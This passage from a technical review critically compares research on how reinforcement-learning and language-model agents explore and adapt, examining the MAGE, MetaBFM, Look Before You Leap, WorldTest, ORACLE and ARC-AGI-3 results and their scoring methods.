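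By default, training rewards every answer and also gives each round credit for the answers that follow. When the researchers removed this extra credit, so that each round got credit only for its own answer, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over seven question sets fell from 46.0% to 43.8%. Nothing else changed, so this is a fairly clean sign that rewarding early searches for later success helps.

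The effect is small, though. The paper reports two different averages for Search-R1, its ordinary RL baseline (42.1% and 43.5%), so a difference of one or two points may not be reliable.

The researchers also tried E-RL²'s approach, with two unrewarded rounds followed by two rewarded ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question set | Search-R1 | MR-Search, every round rewarded | MR-Search, first two rounds unrewarded |
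|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 45.9 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| TriviaQA | 63.2 | 66.6 | 65.1 |
| PopQA | 44.9 | 47.2 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA | 43.9 | 46.8 | 44.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.7 | 43.6 | 39.4 |
| Musique | 18.1 | 22.1 | 21.8 |
| Bamboogle | 40.0 | 45.2 | 44.0 |
| ASearcher | 36.9 | 41.3 | 43.2 |

Free exploration helped only on ASearcher, which needs the longest searches. It lowered accuracy on the other seven sets by an average of 1.7 points, probably because the first answer is often right on easier questions, so ignoring its reward discards useful feedback.

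The gain on ASearcher is also uncertain. The test set has about 1,400 questions, so a gain of 1.9 points is roughly 27 questions and could be chance. The variant may also have had an extra round, because it uses four and the paper reports its default "at turn 3" without making clear whether the count starts at zero. The 4.2-point loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA is less likely to be chance because that set has 7,405 questions.

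### MAGE: rewarding the last attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, wanted training to focus on how well the agent performs after it has adapted. Their method replaces the reward for each attempt with its improvement on the previous one. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the returns of three attempts, the total is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

so only the last attempt counts. However, MAGE also discounts later attempts by 0.6, as LaMer does, and the terms then no longer cancel:

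R₁ + 0.6(R₂ − R₁) + 0.36(R₃ − R₂) = 0.4R₁ + 0.24R₂ + 0.36R₃

The last attempt gets 36% of the weight, twice its share in LaMer, but the first still gets slightly more. (One can also read the paper's formula as counting later attempts more than once, which would shift more weight to the last.)

Yang and colleagues report that MAGE solved 66.4% of Webshop tasks on the first attempt and 100% by the fifth. Their measure again counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so retrying alone can raise the score. Their comparison with LaMer is also doubtful, because their LaMer agent solved only 70.3% of Webshop tasks, while Jiang and colleagues reported 89.1% within three attempts using the same base model with different settings.

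The paper's games are closer to a test of identification, because the agent has to work out from its opponent's moves which of several fixed strategies the opponent is using. In noughts and crosses, MAGE succeeded 67.2% of the time and LaMer 60.2%. In Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, MAGE and GiGPO both scored 65.6% and a model with no training on the game scored 64.8%, so the game hardly separates the methods.

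### MetaBFM: one policy that can explore or exploit

LaMer and MAGE put everything the agent learns about a task into the same text memory. MetaBFM, proposed by Grigsby and colleagues, identifies a task's dynamics separately from its reward. It builds on behaviour foundation models, which train on many possible objectives without any rewards and then adapt to a new one from examples.

To identify the dynamics, a network reads the history of states and actions and summarizes it as a list of numbers. Training makes this summary useful for predicting which action led from one state to the next and what the next state will be like. The predictions don't depend on reward, so the agent can learn to recognize an environment before it can do anything useful there.

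For the reward, a second network describes each state s by a list of features, φ(s). MetaBFM assumes that the reward is roughly a weighted sum of these features, φ(s) · z. After the agent has visited some states and seen their rewards, it chooses the weights z that minimize the squared error:

z = argmin Σ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ) · z)²

Suppose the two features are "near the stove" and "near the sink", and the agent earns 1 at the stove and 0 at the sink. The best weights are (1, 0). The policy has already been trained with many values of z, so it can head for the stove without further training.

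Two settings, α and β, control what the policy does at test time:

| α | β | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Pursues the reward it has estimated through z |
| 1 | 0 | Explores |
| 1 | 1 | Follows the task's reward, like an ordinary meta-RL agent |

The exploring behaviour is trained with its own reward for reaching states that are new in the current trial and finding transitions that the dynamics model predicts badly. It is therefore decoupled, and only the setting in the last row resembles end-to-end training. An experimenter can change how the agent explores without changing its weights, which is useful for measurement.

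Grigsby and colleagues compared two settings of the same policy in ColorGrid, a grid of cells with different rewards whose layout changes from one environment to the next. On a 5 × 5 grid with sparse rewards, the policy did better when set to explore in early episodes and exploit in later ones than when set to exploit throughout. Because the weights were the same, the difference comes from how the agent explored. The experiment used an intermediate version of the method with only the α setting.

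Identifying the dynamics also helped a simulated humanoid robot that learned to copy recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. Its average joint-position error was 132.7 without the dynamics summary and 121.5 with it. A robot trained only under normal conditions had an error of 117.2 in those conditions, so the summary removed about 72% of the extra error from training with varying wind and gravity.

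MetaBFM adapts well to some new rewards. In a navigation task with wind, the agent trained with goals in three quarters of the map and then had to reach goals in the remaining quarter. Estimating z worked much better than following the reward as an ordinary meta-RL agent would. Performance kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although training trials had lasted only three. In another test, a simulated walker trained with rewards only for walking forwards. It learned to crouch and walk backwards when it used z, while ordinary meta-RL did not respond to the new rewards.

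The hardest test used the robot arm in Meta-World. MetaBFM matched ordinary meta-RL on the 45 training tasks but failed on five new ones in both the first and last settings in the table. Grigsby and colleagues then tried a simpler new reward, given for moving to a hidden target that the agent could already reach. With z, the agent kept improving over many episodes, while the reward-following setting stayed near chance. This suggests that the five failures came at least partly from unfamiliar movements, since the agent could identify a new reward when it already knew the movements needed to get it.

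The separate z also gives a fairer informed score than a task ID. An experimenter can calculate z from a large set of states with known rewards, then compare the agent's return using that z with its return after its own exploration. This works on new tasks because z keeps its meaning there.

### Does initial skill weaken the coupling problem?

LaMer and AdA may succeed because their agents could perform part of the task early in training. This is an inference that none of these papers tests directly. In the one-step bandit, the estimated value of exploring rose slowly because an agent that read the note still had to find the right dish by luck. If the agent already understood the note and could make every dish, reading the note would earn the full reward the first time, and its estimated value would rise at once.

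Pretraining could supply this kind of skill, since a language model can read the rules of MineSweeper before it plays. A curriculum could do the same by starting with tasks the agent can complete without much information.

LaMer's figures are consistent with this explanation. The untrained model wins 4.5% of MineSweeper games, but LaMer's training samples up to 24 attempts at each board. If all boards were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the model would win at least once on about two boards in three at the start of training. The same calculation gives 29% of tasks for Webshop.

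The tasks could also explain why LaMer's agents learn to explore. In all of LaMer's environments, an agent can succeed on the first attempt, so it can learn execution before it learns to use earlier attempts. In DREAM's sign-reading task, by contrast, agents that hadn't read the sign learned to avoid every object. So even an agent with no pretraining might avoid the coupling problem in LaMer's environments.

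If initial skill does help, IMPORT's failure on the cooking task suggests that the skill must include being able to act on information in the form that exploration provides. Pretraining isn't always necessary, since the agents in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* learned to explore without it.

Three comparisons would test the explanation more directly:

- **Sign reading:** Train two copies of E-RL². Before the main training, show one copy the sign and teach it to collect the matching object, and give the other the same amount of practice at an unrelated skill. The first copy should then learn to walk round the barrier sooner.
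- **MineSweeper:** Train one language model on the normal game and another on a version that replaces the digits with unfamiliar symbols and doesn't explain them. The mines are equally well hidden in both, but the second model has less initial skill, so it should take longer to learn to explore.
- **Curriculum:** Train two agents on the same tasks, one from easy to hard and the other in random order.

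Each test should count informative actions as well as returns, because initial skill would raise the return even if the agent explored no better.

### Capable models that settle too early

General ability doesn't guarantee good exploration. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested language models on three search games with a fixed number of queries. In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has several low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In TreeSearch, it looks for rewards hidden in a tree, where some branches start with good rewards but don't lead to better ones. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns only how many hidden conditions it has satisfied.

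The score is the best value found, as a fraction of the maximum. A bad query carries no penalty beyond using up that query, and the model doesn't have to act on what it finds. A low score therefore almost entirely reflects poor searching rather than poor execution.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with simple programs. The program for HillSearch spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and places the rest near the best point found so far. The table gives average scores with 48 queries.

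| Game | Simple program | GPT-5, one run | GPT-5, four separate runs of 12 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| TreeSearch | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| MaxSatSearch | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The last column, which shows scores when the 48 queries are split across four runs, helps to explain the failures. Splitting the budget can't help an ideal player, because the runs share no information and a single run could make the same queries. But it raised GPT-5's score on TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94, which suggests that when the model had only one run, it stayed on a poor branch. Splitting made little difference in the other two games.

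These results may understate what GPT-5 could do, because the researchers ran it at its minimal reasoning setting. But more reasoning doesn't always help. GPT-5 mini scored lower at medium effort than at minimal in all three games, falling from 0.77 to 0.58 on HillSearch. Developers have since released stronger models, and these scores can't show whether those still settle too early.

The study is consistent with LaMer's results, because none of the models it tested had been trained on these games with credit for later success. It does suggest that knowing how to play is not enough for a model to explore well. Both studies used versions of Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.27 on HillSearch with 48 queries, so a LaMer-trained copy could play the same games without further training. A higher score would suggest that it had learned to explore in general, not only to recover from mistakes in its training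 environments.

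## Language agents that explore before they are given a task

LaMer's agents knew their goal from the first attempt, so they could look for whatever would help them reach it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) put a language model into an unfamiliar environment without a goal, let it explore for up to 100 steps and had it write a summary of what it found. They then gave an agent a goal and the summary. The researchers could therefore score the exploration before any agent tried to use it.

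They used three text environments. ALFWorld is the set of household chores from the LaMer experiments. ScienceWorld is a simulated house and yard where the agent carries out simple experiments, such as melting a substance. In TextCraft, the agent gathers materials and makes items from recipes it has to discover. A goal in ALFWorld might be to cool a mug and put it on the coffee machine, much like the visible goals in DREAM's benchmarks. The explorer has to identify the house before it knows which goal will come up.

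### Checkpoint coverage

Ye and colleagues score exploration by the share of predefined facts that the explorer comes across:

coverage = checkpoints reached / all checkpoints

A program extracts the checkpoints from the game's internal state. They include places the agent can visit, objects it can use and actions that work on them, such as opening a drawer. It then searches the exploration record for matching text. A place counts once the explorer has received its description, an object once it appears after an interaction, and an action once the explorer has performed it successfully. No language model judges the result, so the same record always gets the same score.

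In a simulated bedroom, one model explored for 49 steps and reached 87% coverage. It picked up a book, tried to take a laptop as well, and found that it could carry only one object at a time. It also opened a drawer and checked what was in the other furniture. Another model stopped exploring the same room on the first step, with a coverage of 0, and its summary described what households are generally like.

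### One executor for every explorer

Ye and colleagues gave every explorer's notes to the same executor, the small model Qwen3-4B, because a strong model pursuing the goals itself would probably succeed more often than a weak one even if their notes were identical. Without notes, Qwen3-4B reached 30.9% of the goals in ALFWorld, 5.2% in ScienceWorld and 34.1% in TextCraft. As with Norman and Clune's fixed exploiter, any real change from these figures must come from the notes.

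The explorer writes its own summary, so the comparison isolates the combined effect of exploring and reporting. A model could look in every drawer and still write useless notes. Having one model summarize all the explorers' records would separate the two.

The table gives each explorer's coverage as a percentage. The number in brackets is the change in the executor's success rate, in percentage points, when it received that explorer's notes.

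| Explorer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 (−0.3) | 32.1 (−0.6) | 15.2 (−1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on task reward | 11.2 (−1.3) | 15.4 (−0.3) | 11.3 (−2.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5 (−2.2) | 29.3 (−0.9) | 20.6 (−3.4) |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on task reward | 32.8 (−0.5) | 12.9 (−1.7) | 10.8 (−0.2) |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 36.8 (−1.6) | 33.7 (−2.1) | 22.1 (−1.5) |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3 (+1.9) | 38.7 (−0.2) | 57.6 (+4.3) |
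| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8 (+6.3) | 89.3 (+11.7) | 82.5 (+7.8) |

The executor did worse with the notes than without them in all 16 cases with coverage below 40%, and better in all five cases with coverage above 50%. Ye and colleagues suggest that shallow exploration fills the prompt with incomplete or distracting material, which would explain the worse results at low coverage.

The 16 losses are weaker evidence than they look. Most are small, and even the 2.2-point loss in ALFWorld is only about six of its 274 test goals. They are also not independent, because every explorer in an environment is compared with the same no-notes score. If Qwen3-4B was slightly lucky without notes in one environment, every change measured there would be too low. The gains from Claude's notes are too large to be explained by luck in the no-notes score.

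The row for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B may also contain an error. Its three listed changes are identical to those from another experiment, in which that model pursued the goals itself, so they may not come from the fixed executor.

### What task reward did to exploration

Ye and colleagues trained two of the models with GRPO, an RL method that samples several attempts from the same starting point and reinforces those that score above their average. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. After training, Qwen3-4B's average coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 22.2% to 12.6%.

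After training, Qwen3-4B's coverage hardly changed in ALFWorld but fell by about half in the other two environments. Part of the drop came from stopping early. The trained Qwen2.5-7B explored for 7 to 12 steps on average, down from 37 to 63 before training. Its training episodes always had a goal, so it may still be able to search but have become worse at following an instruction to explore without a goal. Making every model use all 100 steps would test this. Early stopping can't be the whole explanation, because in ALFWorld the trained Qwen3-4B took nearly twice as many steps as before and still covered slightly less.

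Qwen3-4B's notes did less harm after its coverage fell, with the executor's average loss shrinking from 2.2 points to 0.8. Perhaps the trained model's notes contained too little to mislead the executor. Among the explorers with low coverage, then, the coverage score does not predict how useful the notes will be.

This result also provides little evidence about end-to-end meta-RL, because each attempt was independent of the others, as in the ordinary RL training that Jiang and colleagues compared with LaMer. An agent trained like E-RL² on the same houses might explore much more.

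### Training on coverage as well

*Look Before You Leap* trains exploration and task execution separately within a single network. The model makes one exploration attempt for every five attempts at a goal, and its reward for exploring is the coverage score. This avoids the coupling problem, but the training program needs privileged information, namely the list of checkpoints.

In the next table, each version of Qwen3-4B explores and then pursues the goals itself. Each cell gives the success rate without an exploration phase, then with one.

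| Training of Qwen3-4B | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 → 28.7 | 5.2 → 4.3 | 34.1 → 30.7 | 23.4 → 21.2 |
| Task reward only | 84.6 → 84.3 | 54.9 → 53.1 | 82.2 → 83.1 | 73.9 → 73.5 |
| Coverage reward only | 49.7 → 54.4 | 26.1 → 28.9 | 70.3 → 73.1 | 48.7 → 52.1 |
| Both, interleaved | 90.5 → 92.7 | 55.2 → 56.9 | 85.9 → 89.0 | 77.2 → 79.5 |

The interleaved model averages 3.3 points more than the model trained only on task reward when neither explores first, and 6.0 points more when both do. Less than half of the 6.0-point advantage therefore comes from the interleaved model benefiting more from exploration. The interleaved version of Qwen2.5-7B also leads without exploration, and exploration widens its lead. Its average rises from 70.9% to 73.1% with exploration, while the task-reward version's falls from 68.4% to 67.4%.

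Behaviour in failed attempts helps to explain why the interleaved model leads even without an exploration phase. The task-reward model repeated actions 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error, while the interleaved model repeated actions 24.9% of the time and had a recovery rate of 20.1%. The interleaved model also took more actions to gather information while pursuing a goal. Its success rate without an exploration phase therefore reflects some identification as well as execution.

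Because these models also carry out the tasks themselves, the table can't show how well they explore. A further ALFWorld experiment tests this by giving two explorers' notes to the untrained Qwen3-4B. The interleaved explorer covered more checkpoints than the task-reward explorer at every step limit, and its notes helped the executor more. This is the paper's clearest evidence that training on coverage improves exploration itself, although both sets of notes lowered the executor's success when the explorers had only ten steps.

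The balance between training on exploration and training on goals matters. When the researchers reversed the ratio, with five exploration attempts for each attempt at a goal, ALFWorld success was 79.5% without an exploration phase and 73.2% with one. Exploring helped slightly at ratios on either side of this one, so the result may be a fluke of one training run. It does show that a model trained mostly on exploration can do worse after exploring.

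### Does coverage measure identification?

Coverage counts every checkpoint equally, whether or not it matters for the goal. Suppose a house has 20 checkpoints, and the goal is to cool a mug. One explorer reaches 18 of them (90% coverage) but never finds the mug. Another reaches only five (25%), including the mug and the fridge. The second explorer's notes are better for this goal, despite its lower coverage. An agent that maximizes coverage could spend its time on irrelevant checkpoints, like the version of DREAM that rode irrelevant buses.

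Broad coverage is easier to defend when the explorer doesn't know the goal, because any object might turn out to matter. The procedure also filters the checkpoints by relevance, but Ye and colleagues don't explain how the filter works. A score that weighted each checkpoint by how often the possible goals depend on it would come closer to measuring task identification.

Coverage also combines facts about one house with rules that hold in every house. The location of the mug varies, but an ALFWorld agent can never carry two objects. An untrained executor benefits from learning both, but only the house-specific facts identify the current house. Training on coverage alone raised Qwen3-4B's average success from 23.4% to 48.7% even when it was tested without an exploration phase, so the training must have taught the model something that carries over between environments. An experimenter could separate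 the two kinds of knowledge by giving the executor notes from a different house, since any remaining benefit would come from general rules.

Ye and colleagues partly address this with three altered versions of ALFWorld. One moves objects to new places, one changes what the agent must do before using an object, and one adds similar-looking distractors. The task-reward model's success fell sharply, while the interleaved model with an exploration phase had the highest success and the smallest fall. Moving the objects tests identification most directly, because remembering where mugs usually are then helps the agent little.

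A checkpoint also shows only that a fact appeared in the record, so a coverage score would miss an agent's failure to use the evidence, such as V-MPO's failure in Alchemy.

Later success depends just as heavily on the executor. Claude explored 89.3% of the ScienceWorld checkpoints, but Qwen3-4B reached only about 17% of the goals using Claude's notes. After training on task reward, the same small model reached 54.9% without any notes. So most of the failures with Claude's notes probably come from poor execution or from ignorance of how ScienceWorld works in general, not from gaps in the exploration. A stronger executor might benefit more from the same notes, or might need them less.

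The fixed-executor comparison would be easier to interpret with a second executor, to check whether the explorers still rank in the same order. It would also help to have an informed score, which the researchers could get by giving Qwen3-4B a complete list of the checkpoints. If Qwen3-4B still reached only 17% of the ScienceWorld goals with that list, better exploration could hardly help it.

### WorldTest: changing the environment for the test

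A summary in words suits a language model but would be awkward for many other agents. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes WorldTest, a protocol that doesn't require one. The agent first interacts with an environment without rewards for as long as it likes, and can reset it to the starting state at any time. It then moves to a modified version of the environment, where its actions earn a score.

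The modification is meant to stop an agent from succeeding by repeating what worked before. The agent knows the type of test in advance, but not the details. For example, it might know that a rule will change, but not which rule or when. This gives it more guidance than the explorers in *Look Before You Leap* had.

AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, including simple games and simulations of growing plants. In 17 of them, the same action can have different results. Each grid world has three tests, which makes 129 problems:

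| Test | What the agent does | Score | Kitchen equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | Watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses what the final image contains from six options | 1 if right, otherwise 0 | Working out what is happening in a covered pot |
| Change detection | Interacts until a rule changes, then reports when it changed | 1 for the right step, less if late, 0 if too early | Noticing that someone has moved the knives |
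| Planning | Brings part of the grid into a target arrangement, without resets | 1 if it succeeds, otherwise 0 | Cooking a set of recipes |

The prediction test requires almost no execution, because the agent only has to choose an answer, so a failure must come from poor exploration, poor inference or poor memory. The planning test also requires the agent to choose a sequence of actions, which adds another possible cause of a low score. An agent that did well on prediction and badly on planning would probably have trouble with planning itself, though the two tests may depend on different facts about the same environment.

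### People against five models

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people, recruited online, and five language models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in every environment and on all three types of test. It was close to the maximum, while the models often failed.

The human score for each problem is the 80th-percentile result among the twenty people who attempted it, roughly the fifth-best attempt. The researchers chose this percentile because online participants vary in how hard they try. Each model, however, had only one attempt per problem.

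This choice can make a large difference on tests scored 0 or 1. If each person had a 30% chance of solving a problem, there would be about a 76% chance that at least five of the 20 solved it, which would make the human score 1. A model with the same 30% chance would average 0.3. The human score therefore represents what attentive people can do, not what a typical participant did. Comparing the average person with the average of several model runs would show the gap better.

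When Warrier and colleagues ordered the five models by cost per problem, average scores rose with each more expensive model in 25 of the 43 environments. They take the lack of consistent improvement in the other 18 as a sign that the models' limitations go beyond computing power. But the comparison includes models from different developers, so it doesn't show how one model would perform if it had more time to think.

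The models also date from 2025, and more recent ones may do much better. The tested models' scores varied with the wording of the prompt, but a large gap remained with every wording the researchers tried.

### What the interaction logs show

A reset is useful for experiments because it lets the agent repeat a sequence of actions with one change. If a plant grows after the agent waters it and moves a stone, the agent can reset, water the plant again and leave the stone alone. The agent can also do nothing for a step to see what happens when it doesn't act.

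Judging by the logs, people experimented in this way more than the models did. In 33 of the 43 environments, people reset more often than the models did on average. Claude never reset in 31 environments, Qwen in eight, Gemini Pro in seven, Gemini Flash in four and o3 in three.

After a reset, people tended to replay what they had just done, as an experimenter would when checking the effect of one change. Warrier and colleagues compared the actions just before and just after each reset and found the longest sequence that occurred in the same order in both. This sequence made up 64% of the actions on average for people and 19–36% for the models.

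Another of the paper's measures is less convincing. Resets and deliberate waiting each make up 12.5% of people's actions, but together they make up less than 7% of any model's. The paper describes these as shares of *distinct* actions, so resetting counts once however often a player does it, while clicks on two different cells count as two actions. A model that clicked on 30 different cells and reset ten times would have a reset share of about 3%. The low figures could therefore mean that the models clicked on more different cells. The human interface also records waiting automatically whenever a person does nothing.

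Warrier and colleagues acknowledge that even the stronger evidence doesn't show that better experiments caused the higher human scores. The models also had trouble interpreting evidence, which collecting more of it might not fix. Their written reasoning in the prediction test shows that they sometimes noticed that the new observations contradicted a rule they had inferred, then relied on the rule anyway.

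An experimenter could separate the two problems by giving each model the record of a successful person's exploration before the test. If the model still failed, the experimenter could then give it the environment's rules. The paper includes a program that has the true rules, as a reference for prediction, but no language model that has them.

### An efficiency score that depends on success

WorldTest sets no limit on exploration, so it doesn't penalize an agent for needing a thousand steps to learn what another learns in ten. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this difference. Its benchmark, ORACLE, contains 96 hidden rules, such as ciphers, electrical circuits and the movements of objects. A model tries a fixed number of inputs, sees the outputs and then predicts the outputs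 for new inputs.

They define exploration efficiency as

η = (T\* / T_used) × success

T\* is the smallest number of queries that could reveal the rule, and T_used is the number the agent made. Success is 1 if the agent answers every test question correctly and 0 otherwise. For example, if the rule is a cipher that replaces each letter with another, one query containing the whole alphabet reveals it, so T\* is 1. An agent that answers everything correctly then has an efficiency of 1 if it makes only that query and 0.1 if it needs ten.

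The ratio separates the efficiency of exploration from the quality of the final answer, as Yin and colleagues write, but only among agents that succeed. An agent that makes the perfect query but miscopies a letter in one of its answers has an efficiency of 0, and so does an agent that types ten random words and learns almost nothing. The identification gap has the same weakness.

Fixing the number of queries also distorts the models' scores. An object moving at constant speed has T\* = 2, because its positions at two different times reveal the rule. In the paper's comparison, people used two queries, but the best model had to use all ten before the test began, so it could score no more than 0.2 even though it answered every question correctly. For one difficult circuit, T\* is between 11 and 14, so a model that succeeded with its ten queries would score above the intended maximum of 1. A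 fair comparison would let the models stop querying when they were ready.

The same study tested exploration more directly. Three models investigated circuits and ciphers, either seeing each output immediately or seeing all the outputs only after their last query, when they could no longer adapt their queries to the results. Their accuracy was about the same either way, which suggests that they made little use of the chance to adapt.

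This doesn't always mean their queries were bad. In one example, o4-mini tested a circuit mostly by switching on one input at a time, then answered every test question incorrectly. Yin and colleagues call this strategy inefficient, but in their appendix they recommend starting with exactly these queries and say the queries are sufficient for circuits without long chains of dependent parts. The model may have needed to test a few more combinations of inputs, or it may have drawn the wrong conclusions from useful outputs.

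A program could tell which by counting the possible circuits that remained after the model's queries, as Wang and colleagues did with chemistries in Alchemy. A mistake in the test would not reduce this measure to zero.

### ARC-AGI-3: one score for discovery and execution

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle environments, agents receive no instructions and must discover the goal as well as the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the abilities tested as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution, but the headline score combines them. ARC Prize also compares how many actions agents and people take, counting exploratory actions together with those that carry out a plan. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. At its highest reasoning setting, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes that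 it chose to keep, and 98.6% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. With that software, it reached 99.9% at a lower reasoning setting. These are launch-day figures, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize later revised five metrics. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a score of 100% for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also with special software. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), similar changes to how reasoning and history were kept had already tripled an earlier model's scores. A low score can therefore reflect poor memory as well as poor exploration or execution. An informed score, with the goal and rules given, would help to tell these causes apart.
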